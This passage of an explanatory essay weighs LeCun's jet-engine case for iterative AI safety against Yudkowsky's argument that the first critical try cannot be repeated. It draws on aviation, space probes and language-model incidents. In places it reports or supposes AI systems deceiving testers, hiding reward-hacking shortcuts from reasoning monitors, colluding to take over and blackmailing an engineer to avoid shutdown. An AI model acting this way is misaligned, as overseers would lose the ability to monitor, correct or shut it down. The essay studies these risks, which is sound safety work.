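# Can AI safety be achieved by trial-and-error engineering, as with jet engines?

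## Jet engines: LeCun's comparison and how aircraft became safe

Engineers have made many dangerous machines safe by trial and error. They build one, test it, watch how it fails and correct the next version, a cycle called iteration. AI safety researchers disagree about whether iteration can also make AI systems safe once they become more capable than people. Much of the dispute concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when it could do otherwise.

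Trial and error works only if people can still find the cause of a failure and change the design afterward. An airliner crash meets this condition even if everyone on board dies, because investigators can examine the wreck and the manufacturer can alter the aircraft. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a failure of the first AI able to overpower humanity would leave nobody to fix it. Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. He thinks Yudkowsky's fear misunderstands how engineering works, and he usually compares AI to the jet engine.

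### The turbojet argument

Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quotes an early version of LeCun's comparison from a press event in Paris. LeCun said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered without a turbojet to work on, yet turbojets later became extremely reliable. He said that if an AI turned out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it."

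He put the point differently in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year. He compared Yudkowsky's scenario, in which someone switches on a superintelligent system and it escapes at once, to building the first transatlantic jet and filling it with a thousand passengers without testing it. He said no sane engineer would do that, and that airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning, most of it too technical to explain to outsiders. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that led to modern aviation safety.

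The note weakens LeCun's case less than it might seem to. He has written elsewhere that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but will not wipe out humanity. So he accepts that people may die. His case depends on a limit to how bad any single failure can be, and he relies on gradual progress to provide that limit.

He explained why on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Superintelligence, he said, will not arrive on one particular day. Developers will first build systems about as clever as a cat or a parrot, fit them with guardrails, learn from what goes wrong and work upwards. Many groups will do this at once, and if one group's system goes rogue, the others can use their well-behaved systems against it. According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he argued again in Seoul in October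 2026 that AI advances step by step, across many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

This report uses "continuity" for this assumption that AI abilities grow in steps small enough for each system to inform work on the next. Even with small steps, researchers could learn the wrong lessons, because a cat-level system could be easy to control for reasons that no longer apply to a human-level one. LeCun's argument therefore also depends on "transfer", the degree to which lessons from weaker systems still hold for stronger ones. The 1930 remark makes a fair point that people can specify little in advance about a machine that does not exist, but it gives no evidence for continuity or transfer. It also leaves open whether engineers will gain the knowledge they need before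 AI becomes dangerous.

LeCun's estimate of the time available has also shortened. On the podcast, he expected the necessary research to take at least a decade and probably much longer. In July 2025, he thought human-level AI might arrive within the next decade, though he could not imagine getting onto a good path in less than five years.

### Guardrails by design

LeCun does not expect engineers to reach safe superintelligence by patching today's chatbots. These run on large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from vast amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune the models by training them further on examples of good answers. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that fine-tuning covers the common questions, but the number of possible questions is infinite, and the model can produce nonsense on those that nobody trained it for. On the podcast,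 he agreed with the pessimists that language models are not controllable. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2024) calls instead for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning."

His alternative, objective-driven AI, starts from a world model, a component that predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. By applying the model repeatedly, the system can predict where a sequence of actions would lead. Its developers give it an objective, which scores the outcomes, and guardrails, which rule some outcomes out. Before acting, the system searches for the sequence with the best score among those that break no guardrail. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of the guardrails LeCun has in mind, including subservience to humans, empathy and many simple rules such as "Don't run people over."

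A language model has no such step where someone could insert a rule that every answer is guaranteed to pass. This is the main reason LeCun expects his design to be safer. He also thinks a system needs foresight to be safe. Nam (2026) reports in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* that LeCun asked in Seoul how anyone could be sure a system would act safely if it could not predict the consequences of its actions.

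But the guarantee covers only predicted outcomes, so a plan can pass every guardrail and still do harm if the world model predicts wrongly. Someone also has to write the guardrails. LeCun told TIME that this was less difficult than people thought, since it resembles writing laws for humans. But legislators usually fix laws after someone has found a loophole, and a system that searches through huge numbers of plans for the best-scoring one is well suited to finding loopholes. By July 2025 he was more guarded. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), a record of a public conversation, he says choosing objectives and guardrails is feasible but "not a solved problem".

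LeCun told the podcast's host that no mathematical proof would show the system to be safe. He said it will sometimes do something unexpected because a guardrail was wrong, and the developers will correct it. So "safe by construction" describes the system's overall design, but developers still have to get the guardrails right by trial and error.

The proposal also does not match the AI that people now use. AMI Labs is still developing its world models, while companies already let language models act on their own. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with his 2024 verdict. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he has "zero concerns" about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that he blames badly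 designed containment.

### How jet engines became reliable

The history of jet engines supports LeCun on how much they improved. The Junkers Jumo 004 powered the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter in service. The engine's development began in 1937, and Germany had produced more than 5,000 of them by May 1945, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet*.

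Figures for how long a Jumo 004 lasted range from 10 to about 40 hours, at most a few days of flying for a modern airliner, and none is well documented. Military Wiki's *Junkers Jumo 004* gives 10 to 25 hours, without a citation. A contributor to the forum thread *Materials needed to construct the Junkers Jumo 004* puts the official interval between overhauls at 25 hours or somewhat more and traces the 10-hour figure to pilots' anecdotes. In another thread, *Any good data on life of the Jumo 004?*, a contributor arrives at about 40 hours from engineering papers of 1946 and 1997.

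The causes were physical, and engineers could trace them. Germany built the engines from low-quality steel. A pilot who opened the throttle too fast could inject too much fuel, and the extra heat softened the turbine blades. Later engines soon lasted longer. According to figures quoted in the thread on the Jumo's life, the overhaul life of an American engine, the General Electric J47, rose from 15 hours in 1948 to 625 hours in practice by 1956.

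What happened next is best recorded for flights over oceans. Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful* recounts that piston engines had been so unreliable that airlines wanted at least four of them for a long crossing. Even four were not always enough, and three Boeing Stratocruisers came down in the water after engine and propeller trouble. US rules therefore kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the aircraft's speed on one engine. Regulators relaxed that limit in stages under a programme called ETOPS (extended operations). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) sets out the stages.

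| Longest flying time to an airport | First allowed | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience the airline needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977, Caribbean | no figure given | none |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | about 0.05 | 12 months with that aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 or lower | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| 207 minutes | 2000, North Pacific | no separate figure | approval for 180 minutes |

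Before ETOPS, the FAA's staff thought 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours was the best the industry could do. By 2007 the rate had fallen to 0.01 or lower. Over roughly the same period, ETOPS flights rose from fewer than 1,000 a month to more than 1,000 a day. Chiles (2007) writes that twin-engine jets had by then largely displaced bigger aircraft on the North Atlantic.

Regulators could accept two engines because an aircraft would very rarely lose both. An eight-hour flight on two engines uses 16 engine-hours, so at a rate of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, one engine shuts down about once in 6,200 flights, as Defense Daily calculates. The other engine must then run for up to three hours, and the chance that it fails in that time is about 3 in 100,000. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a loss of both engines about once in 200 million flights.

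Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two failures are independent. ETOPS rules forbid one technician from doing the same job on both engines, since the same mistake could disable both. A lack of fuel can also stop both engines. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner ran out because the ground crew had loaded too little, and in 2001 another lost its fuel through a leak that the pilots had not noticed. Both glided to an airport and landed safely. The FAA called this extremely lucky and required a low-fuel warning on new ETOPS designs.

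LeCun's plan to set good AI systems against rogue ones relies on the same kind of multiplication, with the good systems acting as the second engine. If several companies train their systems by similar methods on similar data, one flaw could appear in all of them, and the protection would be much weaker than the number of systems suggests.

### The conditions behind the record

Iteration made engines safer partly because their failures were easy to notice. When an engine stops in flight, the crew knows, and the airline can record the failure. The aircraft usually lands, so mechanics can take the engine apart to look for the cause. Even in a fatal crash, the loss was confined to the people on board and on the ground below, and the industry continued operating.

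Investigators could also find out why engines shut down. Before approving an aircraft and engine for long flights, the FAA normally wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours of service. It then assessed the cause of each shutdown and drew up a list of corrections. After approval, it monitored the shutdown rate across the worldwide fleet and could demand repairs or withdraw permission if the rate rose too high.

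Those tests and records were informative because an engine does not behave differently when it is being tested. A turbine blade cracks at the same stress whether or not an inspector is present. An AI system that could tell a test from real use might behave well in tests and badly in use. Its developers could then collect a long record of good test results and still know little about how it behaves in use.

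Aircraft engineers also had time to diagnose problems. In an FAA example, a fleet of ten twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates 73,000 engine-hours a year, so it would need more than three years to reach 250,000. A hundred aircraft would need about four months. Popular AI services accumulate use far faster, which supports LeCun's argument, but that experience helps only if developers can diagnose failures before they release something more powerful.

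Regulation contributed more to jet engine safety than LeCun suggests. He said on the podcast that engine makers have no separate group for turbojet safety, because a better turbojet is also a safer one, and that AI likewise needs no special provisions. To show how good engines have become, he cited two-engine jetliners that fly halfway round the world. Those flights were legal only because airlines and manufacturers had met a regulator's limits on engine shutdowns, and the FAA credits the ETOPS requirements for such flights with much of the gain in reliability. The FAA was judging its own programme, but its claim is plausible because manufacturers had to fix recurring faults to keep access to the ocean routes.

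In a July 2025 interview, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic pressed LeCun on the comparison, saying that aviation is among the most regulated industries and AI has hardly any rules. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driving assistance already goes through tests and official authorisation. He said chatbots do not because the risk of major harm from them is small. Aviation regulators, by contrast, kept twin-engine aircraft close to land until they had evidence that flying farther was safe. Each approval covered a specific combination of aircraft and engine, up to a stated distance from an airport. A general-purpose AI system has no obvious equivalent of that distance limit.

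With the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced "early ETOPS", which allowed a new aircraft to be approved for long flights without a trial period in passenger service. The manufacturer had to show that the new aircraft did not repeat the design flaws of its earlier ones, put the aircraft and engine through rigorous ground and flight tests, and run a system for reporting and fixing problems both before certification and in early service. This is the closest jets have come to being right the first time, but it depended on Boeing having decades of failures in similar aircraft to check against. An AI developer who wanted the same exemption would need a comparable list of failures from weaker systems, and good grounds for thinking that the stronger system would not fail in new ways.

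## Space probes: Yudkowsky's argument that the critical try cannot be repeated

After an airliner crash, engineers can find the cause and change the design, but some risks don't allow this kind of correction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life from Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Societies learned to cope with epidemics, car accidents and earthquakes by living through many of them. With an existential risk, Bostrom wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and act in advance. He considered small meteorites a partial exception because they help scientists estimate the odds of a large impact, but he thought most of the serious existential risks had no such milder version. His list of risks already included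 a badly programmed superintelligence, and much of the later argument about AI is over whether the failures of weaker systems can provide similarly useful evidence.

### The argument in "AGI Ruin"

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster published on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky argued that trial and error cannot make AI safe enough. He starts by claiming that some AI system will be the first that could kill everyone. It might, for example, escape onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. A critical try is running a system, or a group of systems, that could permanently disempower humanity if it were misaligned.

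Developers cannot align such a system the way they train a chatbot, by letting it act, marking the bad results and adjusting it, because a bad enough result would kill everyone who could correct it. They have to develop their methods on systems too weak to be dangerous. Those methods must then work on a stronger system with options that the weaker ones never had, and if they fail, developers cannot try again. Yudkowsky thinks developers also cannot just keep to weak systems. He guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

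Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. He expects that researchers with a hundred years and unlimited retries would find out which ideas worked. So he and LeCun hardly differ on what iteration can do when failures are survivable. Yudkowsky's standard for success is also low, since he would count the problem as solved if anyone survived.

He adds that weaker systems will not show all the faults of stronger ones. His main example is an AI that deceives its programmers by appearing aligned. He reasons that if this problem appears neither unusually early nor unusually late, about half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it, when the system may already be hiding them. Researchers could try to produce the later problems ahead of time in the laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions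 that still worked on a real superintelligence.

The figure of one half rests on a guess about where deception falls in the order. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also thinks it matters less than it seems to that deception can hide other problems. He argues that researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can see the other problems and work on those, and if they don't, they are doomed whatever else it was hiding. This is a good answer for faults that deception conceals, but it doesn't address faults that first appear when the system has a real chance of taking over, which Yudkowsky lists separately.

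### Two lost spacecraft

Space probes are Yudkowsky's usual example of machines that engineers cannot retrieve and fix. He examines two in his May 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976. Its designers knew that no technician could reach it, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, with the battery wearing out, controllers sent an update to change how it discharged. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections. NASA also attributes the loss of contact to a faulty command from Earth. Engineers spent months sending commands based on studies of what might have gone wrong, but none worked, according to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983). The lander was programmed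 to keep running until December 1994, according to JPL's *Viking Orbiter 1 Mission Concluded* (1980).

Yudkowsky argues that a means of repair can itself break. He compares it to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold up its weight but do not remove it. For AI, the equivalent of the radio link is the developers' ability to retrain a system or switch it off. LeCun's plan to correct faulty guardrails works only while the system still accepts corrections. But Viking is also evidence that first attempts can succeed, since the lander had finished its primary mission by November 1976 and worked for six years before the bad update.

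NASA launched the Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to start entering orbit around Mars. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) considered about 60 explanations. It could prove none of them, because controllers had switched off the transmitter, as the flight rules required, while the spacecraft pressurised its fuel tanks. The board thought oxidiser had most probably seeped through valves on the way to Mars, met fuel in the pipes during pressurisation, and caused a massive failure there.

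Yudkowsky says the explosion happened slightly later, when the engine restarted, but this does not affect his argument. NASA had flown earlier probes, tested parts on the ground, and understood the relevant chemistry and physics very well, but none of its tests reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

Yudkowsky leaves out a detail that strengthens his case. Managers had originally planned to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. Other spacecraft had run into trouble from pressurising early, so in February 1992 the managers decided to wait until the probe was near Mars, according to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994). Valves meant to hold for five days then had to hold for eleven months. NASA made this change because of earlier failures, and it probably helped to destroy the spacecraft.

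Still, engineers could have asked before launch whether those valves would last. The board criticised NASA for relying too much on hardware and procedures from fundamentally different missions, and it called the probe's separation of fuel and oxidiser inappropriate for an interplanetary flight. Better engineering might therefore have saved the probe without a second try. The two losses also can't show how often first attempts fail, because they were chosen for being losses, whereas both Viking landers reached the surface safely.

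The mission had one chance, but humanity did not depend on it. NASA also survived the failure, and the report listed faults to correct before anyone flew a similar craft. Yudkowsky acknowledges this difference from AI.

### Before and After

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares use another example to illustrate the danger that an AI behaves well only while it is being tested. It comes from *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). "Before" is the period when AI systems cannot kill everyone, and "After" is the period when they could if they preferred to.

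Suppose that people are thinking of making a co-worker called Bob dictator of their country, and they first make him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up and refuse him the job. He has not had the chance to order the army to intimidate parliament, so nobody knows whether he would.

An obvious response is to trick a weaker AI into believing that it could take over, and train it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this trains an AI stupid enough to fall for the trick. A more capable AI would know whether its escape route was real, perhaps because it had built the route itself. Researchers could try to account for this difference with a theory of how AI minds change as they grow more capable, but the first real test of that theory would be the critical try.

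They concede that engineers with a strong theory sometimes succeed on the first try, but say AI research has no such theory. Even a strong theory may not be enough. Newton's mechanics passed almost every test for two centuries, yet it would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. One of the few warnings before Einstein was a tiny unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

Yudkowsky's argument does not require a sudden takeover. He points to the fall of France in 1940, when German troops crossed the Ardennes forest one battalion after another, but too fast for France to learn from the first battalions and rebuild its defences. AI abilities could likewise grow in small steps and still reach the point where failure is irreversible before anyone has learned the right lesson. Gradual growth gives developers more chances to learn, but what they learn before that point must still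 apply after it.

He also accepts in *AGI Ruin* that people can learn from weaker systems, and in the 2026 essay he writes that the Mars Observer might have failed even sooner without earlier experience. But he claims that what people learn this way will not be enough.

### The sharp left turn

In a 2022 essay, Soares described one way alignment could fail, which he called the "sharp left turn". An AI's abilities might begin to work across many new fields within a short time, while its alignment held only in situations like those it trained on. He expected this because failed experiments will push a system with false beliefs about chemistry towards better reasoning, but no similar feedback corrects a system that reasons well in pursuit of the wrong goal.

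Yudkowsky's precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced brains that also turned out to be good at physics and spaceflight. Humans kept those abilities in the modern world but mostly not the concern for leaving descendants, and they invented contraception.

Christiano considers natural selection a weak comparison, because developers can shape an AI deliberately, as breeders shape animals. He thinks that breeding humans for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would probably work across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only far beyond current human abilities. He also sees no reason for developers to train a system at a low level of intelligence and then leap to a high one, since they can keep training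 it as it improves.

This is a serious objection to the sharp left turn, which depends on abilities outrunning the training. It is a weaker objection to the example of Bob, who can behave well through any number of gradual promotions and still want to be dictator. Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, doubts that Bob could hide this ambition so well for so long, and expects to see increasingly large failures first.

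### How much carries over

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he objects that Yudkowsky often goes from this second point to claiming that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments, including ones on small models built to show particular alignment failures.

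Christiano worries more about whether anyone will be forced to use the knowledge. He expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. An engine that kept stopping in flight would have been hard to sell, but a misaligned AI might sell well until it was too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but leaves the scientific problem much the same.

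Defenders of Yudkowsky object that he never said people could learn nothing, and his 2026 essay is clear enough on that point. Commenters under *Irretrievability* argued at length about whether his critics had misread him. One made the more useful reply that the two sides must disagree about how much transfers from weaker systems to stronger ones, and that *Irretrievability* contains no argument that could determine the amount for AI.

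Yudkowsky thinks the change from today's AIs to superintelligence is obviously far larger than the change from NASA's test chambers to space. He also notes, correctly, that AI developers understand their systems much less well than NASA's physicists understood space. But a large change doesn't necessarily affect whether something that worked in testing will still work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The space probes show that even careful engineers with good theories can build something that works in testing and fails in space, but we can't infer from them how often such failures happen, especially in AI.

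### Whether there has to be a critical try

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what the phrase "first critical try" implies. A failure can be unlikely even if nobody could recover from it. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try with respect to deadly poison, since they could not learn from the mistake, but nobody minds because poison is so unlikely. Similarly, Bostrom recalls that some people feared the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, which turned out to be physically impossible.

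Carlsmith then asks who would hold a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to disempower humanity. If a single AI held it, everything would depend on that AI's motives. He thinks people should try to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI, and that they might succeed.

It would be harder to stop a group of AIs from holding the advantage together. The natural way to restrain a powerful AI is to use other powerful AIs, but if AIs B, C and D guard against A, all four could join forces and take over. People could try to keep them from communicating, but many AIs might still grab power at around the same time without any agreement, for instance because a war had made it easier. If the attempts came months apart, people would have more time to deal with each one.

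LeCun's plan to set good AIs against rogue ones could remove the danger from any single system, but several systems could still fail together, as an aircraft's two engines can. Yudkowsky argues that the whole arrangement of AIs policing each other would get only one try.

Carlsmith also gives the Moon landing as an example of people getting something complicated right the first time, which he says they do by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and back. Unlike the Moon, an AI could behave differently if it knew it was being tested, so the closest equivalent would be a test in which the system believed it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust this kind of test.

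### The odds with one try and with many

Being able to try again makes success more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each design for an aligned AI has a 30% chance of working. With a single try, the chance of success is 30%. With four independent tries, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. The gap would be wider if engineers learned from each failure, because the later designs would be better than the first.

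Developers can raise the 30% chance of success before the critical try by testing and repairing the design on weaker systems. Suppose this work gives the design a 95% chance of working if its lessons carry over to the critical try, and leaves the chance at 30% if they do not. If *t* is the chance that the lessons carry over, the overall chance of success is 0.95*t* + 0.30(1 − *t*).

| Chance that the lessons carry over (*t*) | Chance of success in one critical try |
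|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 88.5% |
| 100% | 95% |

On these numbers Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree about everything except *t* and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to go ahead.

One success may not be enough, because developers will probably go on to build something stronger. If each of ten generations is a critical try with a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If *t* is 90% each time, so that each generation has an 88.5% chance, the chance that all ten succeed drops to about 29%.

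The risk may change from one generation to the next. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher whom commenters had accused of misreading Yudkowsky, replied under *Irretrievability* that the number of dangerous rounds will be limited. He said they will end either in catastrophe or when people hand control to AIs that can manage the situation from then on. If the risk began at 5% and halved with each generation, the chance of surviving all ten generations would be about 90%.

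Another commenter under *Irretrievability* uses a series of asteroids to argue that it might not fall. People see the first asteroid ten years ahead and stop it with nuclear weapons. They get only six months' warning of the second, and the third is too big for all the nuclear weapons in the world to stop. Stopping the first two would have taught them little about stopping the third.

Nobody can measure *t* for a critical try before making it, but researchers can check whether a correction that works on a language model in one situation still works in another, or on a more capable model.

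## Language models: what repeated correction has fixed and what it has hidden

Companies that build language models already work iteratively. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each publicly explained why they rely on iteration and what assumptions it depends on.

### The developers' plans

OpenAI calls its policy iterative deployment. It wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice, so it wanted to release weaker systems and learn from them to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. OpenAI shared some of Yudkowsky's worry about the critical try, but it hoped that many smaller tries would prepare people for the larger ones.

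OpenAI was once more cautious. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2 for months for fear of misuse, although the model was feeble by today's standards. OpenAI explained its change of mind in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It reasoned that if powerful AI were going to arrive in one jump, developers could only practise for it, by treating weak systems as more dangerous than they seemed. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

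Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a more exact version of this assumption, which LeCun shares. It assumes "approximate continuity", which means that general abilities will not leap ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Researchers could then test their safety methods on each generation of AI systems and notice when an old assumption stopped holding. But the paper does not assume that progress will be slow in calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, the inputs themselves could grow very fast, and steps that are small relative to the growth in computing power might follow one another within weeks.

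Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) sets out plans for several levels of difficulty in alignment. If alignment is easy, existing training methods may nearly suffice, and the company can turn to problems such as misuse. If it is hard but possible, it will take a great deal of science and engineering. If it is practically impossible, Anthropic sees its job as gathering the evidence and persuading the world to stop. The company also warns that the worst case might look like the best case until very powerful systems exist, so developers could not tell from a long run of successful corrections which case they were in.

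In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that most current models seem pretty well aligned. He said he would probably choose the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach after long reflection over those that an average person would reach. But he remained very worried about later models.

### The case for optimism

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a person. Parents can praise and punish a child, but they can't see or edit the child's brain. Developers can copy a model, run it thousands of times in the same situation, and undo changes that make it worse. They can also train it by gradient descent, a procedure that calculates how each of the model's billions of internal numbers affects its score, then adjusts them all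 slightly to improve the score.

Pope and Belrose think this would work against hidden motives too, because a model secretly plotting murder would use some of its circuitry for the plot, and gradient descent would tend to put that circuitry to better use. They also expect models to learn human values early, because human writing is full of moral judgements. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

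The comparison with a child is partly fair, and it is a reasonable reply to people who picture AI as an alien that developers can only bargain with. But gradient descent improves whatever the score measures. If a model is plotting and the plot never lowers its score, training discourages the plot only because it uses up circuitry, and nobody has shown that this pressure is strong enough to remove it. Developers can also read a model's internal numbers without understanding them. In practice, their control is limited by how well they can tell good behaviour from bad.

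### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it reduced the problem by changing the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, which helps explain why the faults were discovered so quickly.

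*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why testing did not stop the release. The automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

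The flattery probably resulted from changes meant to improve the model. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The company thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and let some users try new versions early. When it released GPT-5 that August, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies on tests designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%.

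This is the sort of repair LeCun has in mind. The fault was visible and OpenAI could reverse it, and the company then improved its tests as well as its model. But users noticed the flattery partly because it was so crude. In the trial, people had already seemed to like the update, and when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many users complained that the company soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. A model that flattered people a little more skilfully might have kept getting good ratings.

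### Correcting only what graders can see

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a more dangerous version of this problem in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a company that trains a very capable model by having people score its work. The graders make mistakes and sometimes prefer a pleasing falsehood to an honest answer. A model that can predict what they will reward can therefore score higher by producing that than by being honest. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

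If the graders catch the model hiding a loss in some accounts and mark it down, it could learn not to hide losses, or only not to hide them where graders will look. Both avoid the penalty, but if hiding a loss still raises the model's score when the graders miss it, further training favours the second. Cotra expected that penalising early signs of a takeover attempt would tend to teach a model to wait, because a model that waited until nobody could correct it would never receive the penalty.

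Her argument assumes that the company takes only the obvious precautions and that the model understands its own situation well. GPT-4o's flattery shows that graders can reward the wrong thing, but the flattery was visible and involved no such planning.

In October 2026, Google reported a case in which correction made a fault harder to see. Models such as Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. A programming model might alter a test so that faulty code passes. In one small training run, which did not feed into any released model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

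Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, says that talk of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during training. Meanwhile, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who watched only the model's reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have concluded that the penalty was working.

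As a rough estimate, if there were 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them unmentioned, and the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, there would be 1,260 at the end. About 459 of those would be unmentioned, four times as many as before. The 61% can't be converted directly into a number of hidden shortcuts, because it measures how often certain terms appeared, and a model can also mention a shortcut in fewer words.

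In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the amount of such talk stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. Training may simply have made some words rarer, so this is not evidence that the model was trying to deceive anyone. Either way, the result is much the same for a developer who relies on reading the reasoning.

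Google could detect the problem because it also had a measure based on the solutions. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode as a reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI researchers had found the same effect in a deliberate experiment published in March 2025. Developers can act on the lesson by keeping the reasoning out of the score.

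Developers may lose some of this evidence anyway. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. If it succeeds, developers will have more of the control that Pope and Belrose describe.

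### Whether corrections carry over

Even a correction that actually removes a fault in one situation may fail in another. Anthropic has tested this on a fault it found in 2025. Models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the behaviour of the Claude 4 models largely to safety training that did not carry over to new uses. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats. This had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chatting, but it did not prepare Claude to act on its own with software tools.

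The researchers first tried the obvious fix, which was to generate thousands of dilemmas resembling the tests and train Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the AI behaved well. They then tried examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved on tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Amounts of training text are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

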